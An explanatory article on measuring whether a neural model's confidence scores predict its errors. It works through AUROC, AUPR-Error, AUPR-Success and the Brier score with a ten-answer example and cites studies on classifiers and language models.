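# Using AUROC, AUPR and the Brier score to test whether a neural model's confidence predicts its errors

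## What is being tested when confidence is used to predict errors?

A neural model that classifies images or answers questions can attach a number to each answer. Researchers call this number a confidence score if higher values are meant to indicate answers more likely to be right. These scores are usually used for triage, where a system acts on the high-confidence answers and sends the rest to a person. This saves labour only if most errors are among the answers sent for review, but neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence.

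Error prediction, also called misclassification detection or failure prediction, is the task of using confidence to tell a model's wrong answers from its right ones. Three common metrics for how well this works are the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) and the Brier score. None of them requires choosing a cut-off.

### The test and its label

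The experimenter freezes the model so that its answers stay fixed, then runs it on held-out cases, which played no part in its training. For each answer, the experimenter records a confidence score and a correctness label, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The statistical question is whether the confidence scores predict the correctness labels.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, ran the whole procedure on gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model with about two billion parameters. The model answered 10,705 held-out questions, nearly all of them from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set in which a given passage contains the answer. A program marked a SQuAD answer right if it contained a reference answer or shared enough words with one, and 81% of all the answers were marked right. Because the marking rule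 creates the labels, a laxer rule would turn some errors into successes with no change in the model.

Most current benchmarks already supply the two columns of data needed, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Yet in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they found many accuracy scores but no check of whether stated confidence matched accuracy. Open-ended writing is harder to test because many answers are acceptable and there is no settled standard for what counts as correct.

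The correctness label is different from the class label that the model has to predict, though the two are easily confused. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a classifier that sorts photographs into apes and bears. The class label of a photograph is "ape" or "bear". The correctness label records only whether the classifier chose that class, so a correctly classified ape and a correctly classified bear both get a 1. The AUROC formula is the same for both kinds of label, but on class labels it measures how well the classifier separates apes from bears, while on correctness labels it measures how well confidence separates the classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes.

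The labels record one model's mistakes, so a second classifier run on the same photographs produces a different set of labels. An unusual photograph counts as an error only if the model misclassifies it, and a model can also misclassify ordinary photographs. Jaeger and colleagues criticise researchers who work on out-of-distribution detection (spotting inputs unlike the training data) because many of them promise to catch a classifier's failures, then score their methods on whether they catch unusual inputs.

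Psychologists made the same distinction when they studied how well people judge their own answers. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes a "type 1" analysis, which compares a person's responses with the stimulus, and a "type 2" analysis, which compares the person's confidence with whether the response was correct. Testing whether a neural model's confidence predicts its errors is a type 2 analysis of the model.

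### Where the confidence comes from

The test accepts a number from any source, and five sources are common:

- **Maximum softmax probability.** A classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which converts its raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one, and the probability of the class it picks serves as its confidence.
- **Token probability.** A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes, and an average over the tokens of the answer gives a score for the whole.
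- **Verbalised confidence.** The prompt asks the model to state how sure it is, typically as a number from 0 to 100.
- **Agreement between samples.** The model answers the same question several times, and the share of samples that match the chosen answer becomes the confidence.
- **A trained probe.** A small classifier reads the model's internal activations and learns from graded answers to predict whether a new answer is right.

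Each method has variants. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model its own proposed answer and used the probability it gave that the answer was true as its confidence. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared sampled answers by meaning, since the same idea can be worded in many ways.

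These sources can disagree about the same answer, so a test result applies to the combination of a model and a method of getting confidence from it. The sources also differ in how many distinct values they produce. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence on a set of film-review sentences and got eight distinct values, with more than half of the answers at exactly 95%.

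### Ten answers and one threshold

In an invented example, a model gives ten answers with evenly spaced confidences. Seven answers are right, and the three wrong ones have confidences of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.50. We call this arrangement Ordering A.

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

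The error rate is the share of answers that are wrong, here 3 in 10. Confidence gives some information about which answers are wrong, because it averages about 0.76 over the right answers and 0.65 over the wrong ones. But it is far from separating them cleanly, since the wrong answer with confidence 0.85 ranks above five of the seven right answers.

To act on these numbers, someone has to pick a threshold, a cut-off at or above which the system accepts an answer and below which it flags the answer for review. A threshold of 0.70 sorts the ten answers like this:

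| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (0.70 or more) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Flagged (below 0.70) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Suppose first that right answers are the "positive" class, the one to be found. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of right answers that the threshold accepts, 5 of 7, or 0.71. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 1 of 3, or 0.33. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, 5 of 6, or 0.83.

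Someone looking for errors would use the same table but make wrong answers the positive class. Recall is then the share of errors that the threshold flags, 2 of 3. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, 2 of 4, and the false positive rate is the share of right answers that are flagged, 2 of 7. Precision has dropped from 0.83 to 0.50, although the confidences and the threshold are the same. Readers therefore need to know which class was positive to interpret a reported precision or recall.

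A single accuracy figure is not enough to summarize the table. The threshold classifies seven answers correctly, accepting five right ones and flagging two wrong ones. Accepting every answer would also give seven correct classifications, but would find no errors. The figure also depends heavily on the threshold. Only four classifications are correct at 0.85, and eight are correct at 0.65, although the confidences are the same.

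The problem gets worse as errors get rarer. If a model is wrong on 2% of cases, a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) did not compare detectors by accuracy in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

Real data can show the same reversal. The best-ranking score that Alves and Vermeersch tested was a probe. At a threshold of 0.5, with right answers as the positive class, it had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.76. These figures imply that the probe classified about 77% of answers correctly, against 81% for accepting every answer. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, was also lower, at 0.84 against 0.89. The probe does worse on both measures mostly because of where the threshold is set.

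### Discrimination and calibration

Confidence can be informative in two ways. Discrimination is how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely it matches the observed share of right answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.8 are right. A model can have either property without the other. Discrimination depends only on the order of the confidence scores, whereas calibration depends on their values.

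Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't discriminate between right and wrong answers because no threshold can split identical scores. A hypothetical model that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one would have the opposite problem. A threshold of 0.985 would catch every error, but anyone who read 0.98 as the probability of being right would be badly misled, since none of those answers is right.

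The experiment by Alves and Vermeersch produced less extreme versions of both. When the language model wrote down its own confidence along with its answer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy (the expected calibration error, or ECE) was only 0.07, but the scores were almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. A threshold of 0.5 accepted nearly every answer, and no threshold produced a set of accepted answers that was 90% right. The probe had a higher ECE, 0.22, because its scores were too low, but a threshold on those scores could accept 62% of the answers with 95% of them right.

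The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which was trained on about 75,000 graded answers to questions of the same kind. On six unfamiliar data sets, the share of answers it could accept at 95% accuracy fell to 21%. Results from a two-billion-parameter model are also weak evidence of what larger models can report about themselves. These limitations don't affect the distinction between the two properties.

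Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. Alves and Vermeersch applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed accuracy, and the probe's ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006. The scaling kept the answers in the same order, so it didn't change the probe's discrimination, and it could not have improved the discrimination of the model's self-reported confidence either. Kadavath and colleagues found that putting more worked examples in the prompt helped their models' self-evaluation mainly by improving calibration, with less effect on how well it separated right answers from wrong.

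Researchers disagree about how much each property matters. Jaeger and colleagues argue that a system which only filters answers needs only good ranking, since its operators can set the cut-off on a validation set without reading the scores as probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment than calibrated scores, which match the actual probability of being correct. Medical statisticians have settled on asking for both. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, sets an assessment of each as the minimum for any paper on a prediction model.

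### How the three metrics came to the task

Hendrycks and Gimpel set out to standardize the tasks and metrics for error prediction, with maximum softmax probability as the baseline. They chose AUROC because it covers every threshold. They added AUPR because they thought AUROC was less than ideal when one class greatly outnumbers the other, as correct predictions outnumber errors for any decent classifier.

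An uninformative confidence score gets an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives, so AUPR depends on which class is treated as positive. "A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" therefore reports it twice, once with right answers as positives (AUPR-Success) and once with wrong answers as positives (AUPR-Error), and gives a random detector's score beside each.

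Later papers adopted these scores. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) lists AUROC and both AUPRs among "the standard metrics used in the literature", citing Hendrycks and Gimpel. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same three scores to verbalised confidence and agreement between sampled answers in language models, and uses ECE separately for calibration.

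The Brier score is much older and came from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted to stop forecasters at the US Weather Bureau from "playing the system" by announcing something other than what they expected to get a better score. His worked example has ten forecasts, the same number as Ordering A, with rain on three occasions. For error prediction, the event being forecast is that the model's answer is right.

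The Brier score was designed for probability forecasts, such as the chance of rain, and this restricts where it can be used. A confidence score may be any number that tends to rise with correctness. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because models' verbalised confidence is often on the wrong scale, and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values. Kadavath and colleagues could read their scores as probabilities, and they used the Brier score where better discrimination came with worse calibration.

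## What does AUROC measure, and what does it ignore?

The threshold of 0.70 in the ten-answer example gave one true positive rate and one false positive rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these two rates against each other at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so it measures discrimination but not calibration.

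### From thresholds to a curve

Right answers are again the positive class. When the threshold is above 0.95, the system accepts nothing, so both rates are zero. As the threshold drops past one answer at a time, each right answer accepted raises the true positive rate by 1/7, and each wrong answer accepted raises the false positive rate by 1/3.

| Threshold | Answer that comes in | False positive rate | True positive rate |
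|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 0 | 1/7 |
| 0.90 | right | 0 | 2/7 |
| 0.85 | wrong | 1/3 | 2/7 |
| 0.80 | right | 1/3 | 3/7 |
| 0.75 | right | 1/3 | 4/7 |
| 0.70 | right | 1/3 | 5/7 |
| 0.65 | right | 1/3 | 6/7 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 2/3 | 6/7 |
| 0.55 | right | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.50 | wrong | 1 | 1 |

With the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical one, the curve is a staircase. It goes up for each right answer and across for each wrong one. The area beneath it consists of three columns, one per wrong answer, each 1/3 wide. A column's height is the share of right answers already accepted when the threshold reaches that wrong answer:

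AUROC = 1/3 × (2/7 + 6/7 + 7/7) = 15/21 ≈ 0.714

If all seven right answers ranked above all three wrong ones, the staircase would go straight up the left edge and the area would be 1. Random confidences give an area of 0.5 on average, and a ranking that puts every wrong answer above every right one gives 0.

### The area as a share of pairs

The number 15/21 can also be found by counting pairs. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer at 0.85 has two right answers above it, the one at 0.60 has six, and the one at 0.50 has all seven, so the right answer has the higher confidence in 15 of the 21 pairs. Someone who drew one of these pairs at random and guessed that the more confident answer was right would succeed 71% of the time.

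Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists. The equivalence holds for score distributions of any shape. In their example, one reader rated 109 CT scans on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Pairing each of the 58 normal scans with each of the 51 abnormal ones gives 2,958 pairs, worth up to one point each. The reader's ratings scored 2,642 points, or 0.893 of the total. The area under the ROC curve drawn from the same ratings with straight line segments is also 0.893.

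Because the scale had only five points, 310 of those pairs tied, and each tie counted as half a point. The geometry requires this. Answers with equal confidence pass the threshold together, so the curve moves up and across at once, along a diagonal that cuts the rectangle in half. Suppose the wrong answer at 0.85 in Ordering A had a confidence of 0.80, level with the right answer below it. That pair would earn half a point instead of none, and AUROC would be 15.5/21, or 0.738. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 ties on every pair and gets exactly 0.5. (Very coarse confidence scales cause further problems.)

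AUROC stays the same if wrong answers become the positive class and the scores are also reversed, so that low confidence counts as evidence of error. The same pairs are compared, and each still counts as correctly ordered when the right answer has the higher confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel write this as P(S > E) = P(−E > −S), where S is the score of a correctly classified case and E that of an error. Relabeling the classes without reversing the scores gives 1 minus the correct AUROC, which is 0.286 here.

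### Every pair counts the same

AUROC counts every correctly ordered pair equally, wherever it lies in the ranking. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that swapping a negative case with a positive case directly below it raises AUROC by the same amount whether the two are near the top or the bottom.

Ordering A has two such places. The wrong answer at 0.85 sits just above a right one at 0.80, and the wrong answer at 0.60 sits just above a right one at 0.55. Swapping either pair brings the total to 16 of 21 pairs, an AUROC of 0.762. But someone who accepts only the three most confident answers benefits only from the first swap, which removes the one error among those three.

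McDermott and colleagues think equal credit is right for comparing models when nobody has a particular use in mind, because there is no reason to prefer fixing one ranking mistake over another. That argument no longer applies once the use is known. A team that will act only on its most confident tenth of answers has little reason to care about the order of the rest, yet most of the pairs counted in its AUROC may come from those remaining answers.

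AUROC gives every pair equal credit, but some errors affect it more than others. The wrong answer at 0.85 alone accounts for five of the six misordered pairs. One confident mistake can therefore lower AUROC a lot in a small test, but the size of the drop depends on how many right answers the mistake outranks, not on its exact confidence. Raising that answer's confidence from 0.85 to 0.89 would not change AUROC.

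### Rescaling and overconfidence

Any strictly increasing change to the confidences keeps every pair in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. In Ordering A, the average confidence is 0.725, close to the 70% of answers that are right. Replacing each confidence c with 0.9 + c/10 gives scores from 0.95 to 0.995, with an average of about 0.97. The model is now badly overconfident, but its AUROC is still 0.714.

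Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a handwritten-digit classifier whose AUROC for error prediction was 0.97, even though it gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 86%. Those confidences were far too high to read as probabilities of being right. The AUROC was still high because it depends only on how answers rank by confidence, and the wrong answers ranked below most of the right ones.

AUROC also ignores how much higher a model's confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, asked 13 language models to choose between two of their own solutions and state a confidence. Over 17,420 choices, average confidence was only 0.005 higher when the choice matched the verdict of a panel of judge models. The models probably did discriminate poorly, since average confidence was lower for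 matching choices in 21 of 52 combinations of model and data set, but the small average difference alone doesn't show this. The hypothetical model that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one has a difference of only 0.01 and an AUROC of 1.

The change has to be *strictly* increasing, because a change such as rounding can turn an ordered pair into a tie. Histogram binning, a calibration method that replaces all the scores in a range with a single value, destroys the order within that range. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, therefore advise against it when a system will use confidence to decide which answers to accept.

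### The error rate

AUROC also stays the same when errors become rarer or more common, provided that the confidence distributions of right and wrong answers do not change. This is because the ROC curve plots the true positive rate, which is calculated only from right answers, against the false positive rate, which is calculated only from wrong ones.

If we replace each right answer in Ordering A with ten copies, there are 70 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and the error rate falls from 30% to about 4%. Confidence orders 150 of 210 pairs correctly, so AUROC is still 0.714. But a threshold of 0.70 now flags 22 answers instead of four. Only two of the flagged answers are wrong in either case, so a reviewer now has to read eleven answers on average to find each error, instead of two.

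The proviso matters because a more accurate model's errors are not usually a random sample of the old model's errors. The new model may fix the easy errors and keep the hard ones, which changes the confidence distributions along with the error rate and complicates any comparison between the models.

### Temperature scaling can change the order

Many researchers recalibrate a classifier by temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs for all the classes, called logits, by one positive constant, the temperature T, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 evens the probabilities out, and one below 1 sharpens them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes the method as the simplest extension of Platt scaling to many classes. Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

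With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change AUROC even though it preserves the order of the classes within each case, because AUROC depends on the order of the cases. Corbière and colleagues write that temperature scaling "doesn't affect the ranking of the confidence score". This is correct for two classes but wrong for more, and the image-classification sets in their own experiments had ten or a hundred.

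The formula for the maximum softmax probability makes the difference clear. Call the distance from the top logit down to another class's logit that class's gap. Then

confidence = 1 / (1 + sum of e^(−gap/T) over all the other classes)

With two classes there is only one gap, and the case with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more, confidence depends on a sum, and a change of temperature affects large and small gaps differently. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes:

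| | Gaps to the other two classes | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 and 1 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second input | 0.1 and 3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input has two competing classes with moderate probabilities, and the higher temperature raises both considerably. The second has one competing class that is already so close to the top class that it can gain little, and another that starts with a probability near zero. The higher temperature therefore reverses the order of the two inputs' confidence, so if the first answer is right and the second wrong, the pair goes from correctly to incorrectly ordered. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) has a similar example with three images and four classes, in which temperatures of 0.3, 1 and 3 produce three different rankings.

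In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed how well confidence selected right answers. They expect reordering to matter little in practice because two cases swap only at isolated temperatures, and only if their logits are finely balanced. That theoretical argument seems too strong. A pair ends up reversed if its crossing point lies anywhere between the old temperature and the new one, so the new temperature doesn't have to hit that point exactly.

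The effect can be large. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) studied 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For one of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, fitting the temperature in the usual way raised AUROC from 0.773 to 0.811, and choosing it specifically to help the system accept right answers raised AUROC to 0.861. An older network, VGG16, stayed at about 0.866 with either temperature. Cattelan and Silva picked EfficientNet-V2-XL for its unusually poor confidence scores and VGG16 because its scores were already good, so the two models are close to opposite extremes.

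They attribute this to some networks spreading too much probability over low-ranked classes. In another network, EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th and lower together had about twice the probability of the second-ranked class. A temperature below 1 nearly eliminates the probability on these classes, so confidence then depends mainly on the gap between the top two. Anyone who applies temperature scaling to a classifier with more than two classes should therefore recompute AUROC afterwards.

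### Testing AUROC against chance

Even random confidences rarely give an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on a finite test set. The standard way to check whether the difference from 0.5 is more than chance is the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also called the Mann–Whitney test. Its null hypothesis is that the confidences of right and wrong answers come from the same distribution.

To run it on Ordering A, we number the answers from 1 for the lowest confidence to 10 for the highest. The right answers have ranks 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10, which add up to 43. The smallest possible sum for seven answers is 28, and the difference, 15, is the number of correctly ordered pairs. Dividing 15 by the total of 21 pairs gives the AUROC, 0.714, so the test statistic is AUROC in another form. Under the null hypothesis, all 120 ways of placing three wrong answers among ten positions are equally likely, and 23 of them order at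 least 15 pairs correctly. An AUROC of 0.714 or higher would therefore occur by chance 19% of the time, so ten answers are too few to show that it reflects a real signal.

With larger samples, a normal approximation replaces the counting. The standard error formula in Hanley and McNeil simplifies, when there is no signal and no ties, to

standard error = √[(R + W + 1) / (12 × R × W)]

where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. For 8,000 right and 2,000 wrong answers this is about 0.007, so any AUROC above roughly 0.514 is significant at the usual 5% level. A score of 0.52 would pass easily, although it means that confidence orders 52 pairs in 100 correctly, where coin tosses would manage 50. No one could run a useful review queue on that.

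Passing the significance test therefore shows only that some signal exists. Hendrycks and Gimpel found high statistical significance in all their experiments, including the AUROC of 0.97 for detecting errors on handwritten digits and one of 0.61 for telling weblog text from newswire. The 0.61 is just above the range of 0.5 to 0.6 that counts as a fail on their rough scale for AUROC, which they call debatable. The AUROC itself, with a confidence interval, is much more informative than the p-value.

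An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't prove that confidence is uninformative, even with unlimited data. Suppose a model's wrong answers all have middling confidence, while half of its right answers have higher confidence and half have lower. AUROC is exactly 0.5 because it measures only how well single confidence thresholds separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone who knew the pattern could still identify every error by selecting the answers with middling confidence.

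## What does AUPR measure, and why are there two versions?

When Ordering A was given ten times as many right answers, its AUROC stayed at 0.714, but a reviewer had to read eleven flagged answers instead of two to find each error. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does change, because precision depends on how common errors are. It also depends on which class is treated as positive, so there are two versions. AUPR-Error treats wrong answers as positive, and AUPR-Success treats right answers as positive.

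### Computing both versions

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. To find AUPR-Error for Ordering A, we start with the least confident answer and flag one more answer at a time. Recall rises only when the newly flagged answer is an error. Average precision, the usual way to compute the area under the curve, is the mean of the precision values at those steps.

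| Confidence of the error | Answers flagged so far | Errors among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

AUPR-Error = (1 + 2/3 + 3/8) / 3 ≈ 0.681

For AUPR-Success we start at the other end, accept the most confident answers first, and note the precision each time a right answer comes in:

AUPR-Success = (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/5 + 5/6 + 6/7 + 7/9) / 7 ≈ 0.860

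Software packages differ in how they compute the area, and *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* shows that ten popular tools can rank the same classifiers differently.

The two versions of AUPR have different base values, so the higher number is not the better result here. If confidence were uninformative, any batch of flagged answers would contain about the same share of errors as the whole test set, so precision would stay near 0.3 at every level of recall. The base value of AUPR-Error is therefore the error rate, 0.3, and the base value of AUPR-Success is the accuracy, 0.7. Ordering A exceeds the base value by 0.38 for AUPR-Error but by only 0.16 for AUPR-Success.

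These base values are accurate only for large test sets. With ten answers, random orderings average higher, at 0.45 for AUPR-Error and 0.76 for AUPR-Success, because an error that happens to come first gives a precision of 1.

### Why the positive class matters

AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, as long as the scores are reversed when the classes are swapped, because each of its two rates is calculated within a single class. Precision depends on both classes. AUPR-Error calculates it on the flagged answers and AUPR-Success on the accepted ones.

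The difference is large when a model is accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported these results for three image classifiers, with maximum softmax probability as the confidence score:

| Data set | Error rate | AUROC | AUPR-Success | AUPR-Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.62 |

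On MNIST and CIFAR-10, AUPR-Success rounds to 1.00 mainly because nearly all the answers are right. On MNIST its base value is 0.98, and even the worst possible confidence score, which ranks every error above every right answer, would get about 0.93. An AUPR-Success as high as 0.98 on MNIST may therefore mean that confidence carries no information about which answers are right. On CIFAR-100 the base value is only 0.79, so the ranking accounts for more of the 0.96 score.

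AUPR-Error has much more room to vary, but it also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. It is highest on CIFAR-100, where AUROC is lowest. A fifth of that classifier's answers are wrong, so even ranking them at random would give an AUPR-Error of about 0.2.

### How the two areas weight false alarms

McDermott and colleagues prove that AUROC and AUPR differ mainly in how they weight false positives. In error prediction with wrong answers as positives, a false positive is a right answer that the system flags as wrong.

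For each error, set the threshold at that error's own confidence, so that the system flags the error and everything below it. Let F be the share of right answers that it flags (the false positive rate), and let G be the share of all answers that it flags. Then their Theorem 1 becomes:

AUROC = 1 − average of F over the errors

AUPR-Error = 1 − accuracy × average of F/G over the errors

The second formula follows from the definition of precision. Flagged right answers make up accuracy × F of the whole test set, and dividing by G gives their share of the flagged answers. Precision is 1 minus that share. For Ordering A the terms are:

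| Confidence of the error | F | G | F/G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.143 | 0.3 | 0.476 |
| 0.85 | 0.714 | 0.8 | 0.893 |
| Average | 0.286 | | 0.456 |

AUROC is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714, and AUPR-Error is 1 − 0.7 × 0.456 = 0.681, as before. Because F is divided by G, a false alarm lowers AUPR-Error more near the start of the review queue, where the system has flagged little else, than near the end. The error at 0.85 has five times as many false alarms ahead of it as the error at 0.60, but its F/G is less than twice as large.

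Theorem 2 applies this to single ranking mistakes. While AUROC gives equal credit for swapping any two misordered neighbours, AUPR rises more the nearer the pair is to the end of the ranking where the search for positives begins. For AUPR-Error that is the low-confidence end, and for AUPR-Success it is the high-confidence end. Ordering A has one such pair near each end:

| | AUROC | AUPR-Error | AUPR-Success |
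|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering A | 0.714 | 0.681 | 0.860 |
| After swapping the answers at 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.762 | 0.698 | 0.895 |
| After swapping the answers at 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.874 |

AUPR-Error rises six times as much from the low-confidence swap as from the high-confidence one, while AUPR-Success rises more than twice as much from the high-confidence swap as from the low-confidence one.

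AUPR-Error is therefore high when the least confident answers are mostly errors, and it depends little on how confident the most confident errors are. If the confidence of the error at 0.85 rose to 0.99, making it the most confident answer, AUPR-Success would drop from 0.860 to 0.741 and AUROC from 0.714 to 0.619, but AUPR-Error only from 0.681 to 0.656.

The effect is clearer in a larger test. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 20 errors, and 19 of the errors are its least confident answers. If the last error moves from the middle of the right answers to the highest confidence of all, AUROC falls from 0.975 to 0.950, while AUPR-Error only falls from 0.952 to 0.951. AUPR-Error would therefore hardly reveal an error that matters to anyone who plans to act on the most confident answers without review. AUPR-Success is meant to be sensitive to such errors, and it does fall by more, from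 0.999 to 0.993. But the high accuracy compresses its scale so much that the change is easy to overlook, and rounding to two decimals would leave a difference of only 0.01.

### The dispute over rare positives

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUPR alongside AUROC because errors are rare, and many researchers consider AUPR the better metric whenever positives are rare. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made this case for biologists, who often search for a few real genes among thousands of candidates.

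One simulation tested classifiers on 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At a threshold where one classifier found half of the positives, it raised 160 false alarms in the balanced set and 1,600 in the unbalanced one. Its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, but its ROC curve stayed the same. Another classifier had the same AUROC, 0.8, but a higher AUPR because it put more of its positives at the very top of the ranking.

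AUROC and AUPR also gave different rankings on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five programs on 13,555 candidate genes, of which 111 were known microRNA genes. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, with an AUPR of 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 but the best AUPR, 0.106, which is low but about 13 times the base value.

McDermott and colleagues reject the general preference for AUPR. Theorem 2 holds whether positives are rare or common, so AUPR's distinguishing feature is its emphasis on the top of the list, and only the intended use can justify that emphasis. They recommend AUPR for choosing candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where only the top of the list matters and false positives waste money. For early cancer screening they recommend AUROC, because the worst outcome is a missed case, and missed cases are the positives with low scores. They also dismiss the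 complaint that AUROC looks too high on unbalanced data, because a metric for comparing models needs to rise with the right improvements, whether its values are high or low.

A team with time to review only a few of a model's answers is like the drug developers, and AUPR-Error suits it. A team that has to catch nearly every error is more like the cancer screeners, but AUPR-Error gives the least weight to the errors this team is most likely to miss.

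The claim that AUPR is superior seems to have spread largely by repetition. McDermott and colleagues searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only works that never made the claim.

Their other objection is that optimizing AUPR can favor groups in which positives are more common. Suppose positives are much rarer in one of two groups, and the scores are calibrated for that group. Theorem 3 states that as its positives become ever rarer, the single swap that raises AUPR most will almost certainly involve two members of the other group. In a simulation with positive rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the changes that most improved AUPR improved the ranking for the 5% group. In the more realistic version, it also made the ranking worse for the 1% group. Choosing changes by AUROC improved the ranking for both groups.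 On four real data sets, results were mixed where the groups had similar positive rates, but the bias grew as the rates diverged.

In error prediction, the favoured group would be the questions the model gets wrong more often, perhaps those in a language where it performs poorly. This is less clearly unfair than in medicine, since the extra attention goes to the people for whom the model works worst. But the rarer errors in other languages could still be ranked badly.

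Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) responded to Saito and Rehmsmeier in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. In their simulations, AUROC stayed constant as the share of positives fell from 50% to 1%, while AUPR changed drastically. Saito and Rehmsmeier report the same behaviour but think AUROC hides poor performance, whereas Richardson and colleagues think it correctly describes a classifier that hasn't changed. For users who care about the highest-ranked predictions, Richardson and colleagues recommend a partial AUROC, calculated only up to a false positive rate such as 0.1. This measure separated two classifiers that had equal AUROCs, and it did not vary with the share of positives.

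They also compared an advanced and a simple method for predicting which parts of an antibody bind to their target. The advanced method scored 0.09 higher on AUPR but only 0.02 higher on AUROC. The AUROC gap was smaller because the advanced method's advantage was concentrated at the top of the ranking. The scarcity of positives was not the cause, since AUROC was the same when they resampled the data to have equal numbers of each class.

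Papers still disagree about whether AUROC is misleading when positives are rare. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" and warns against confusing the rarity of positives with the seriousness of mistakes. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, says that AUROC can be misleadingly high when true negatives dominate and that AUPR is far more informative. *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (2026) uses three data sets with under 3% positives to argue that AUROC can hide differences that matter when false positives and false negatives are not equally serious. That argument is about how serious each kind of error is, and McDermott and colleagues could accept most of it.

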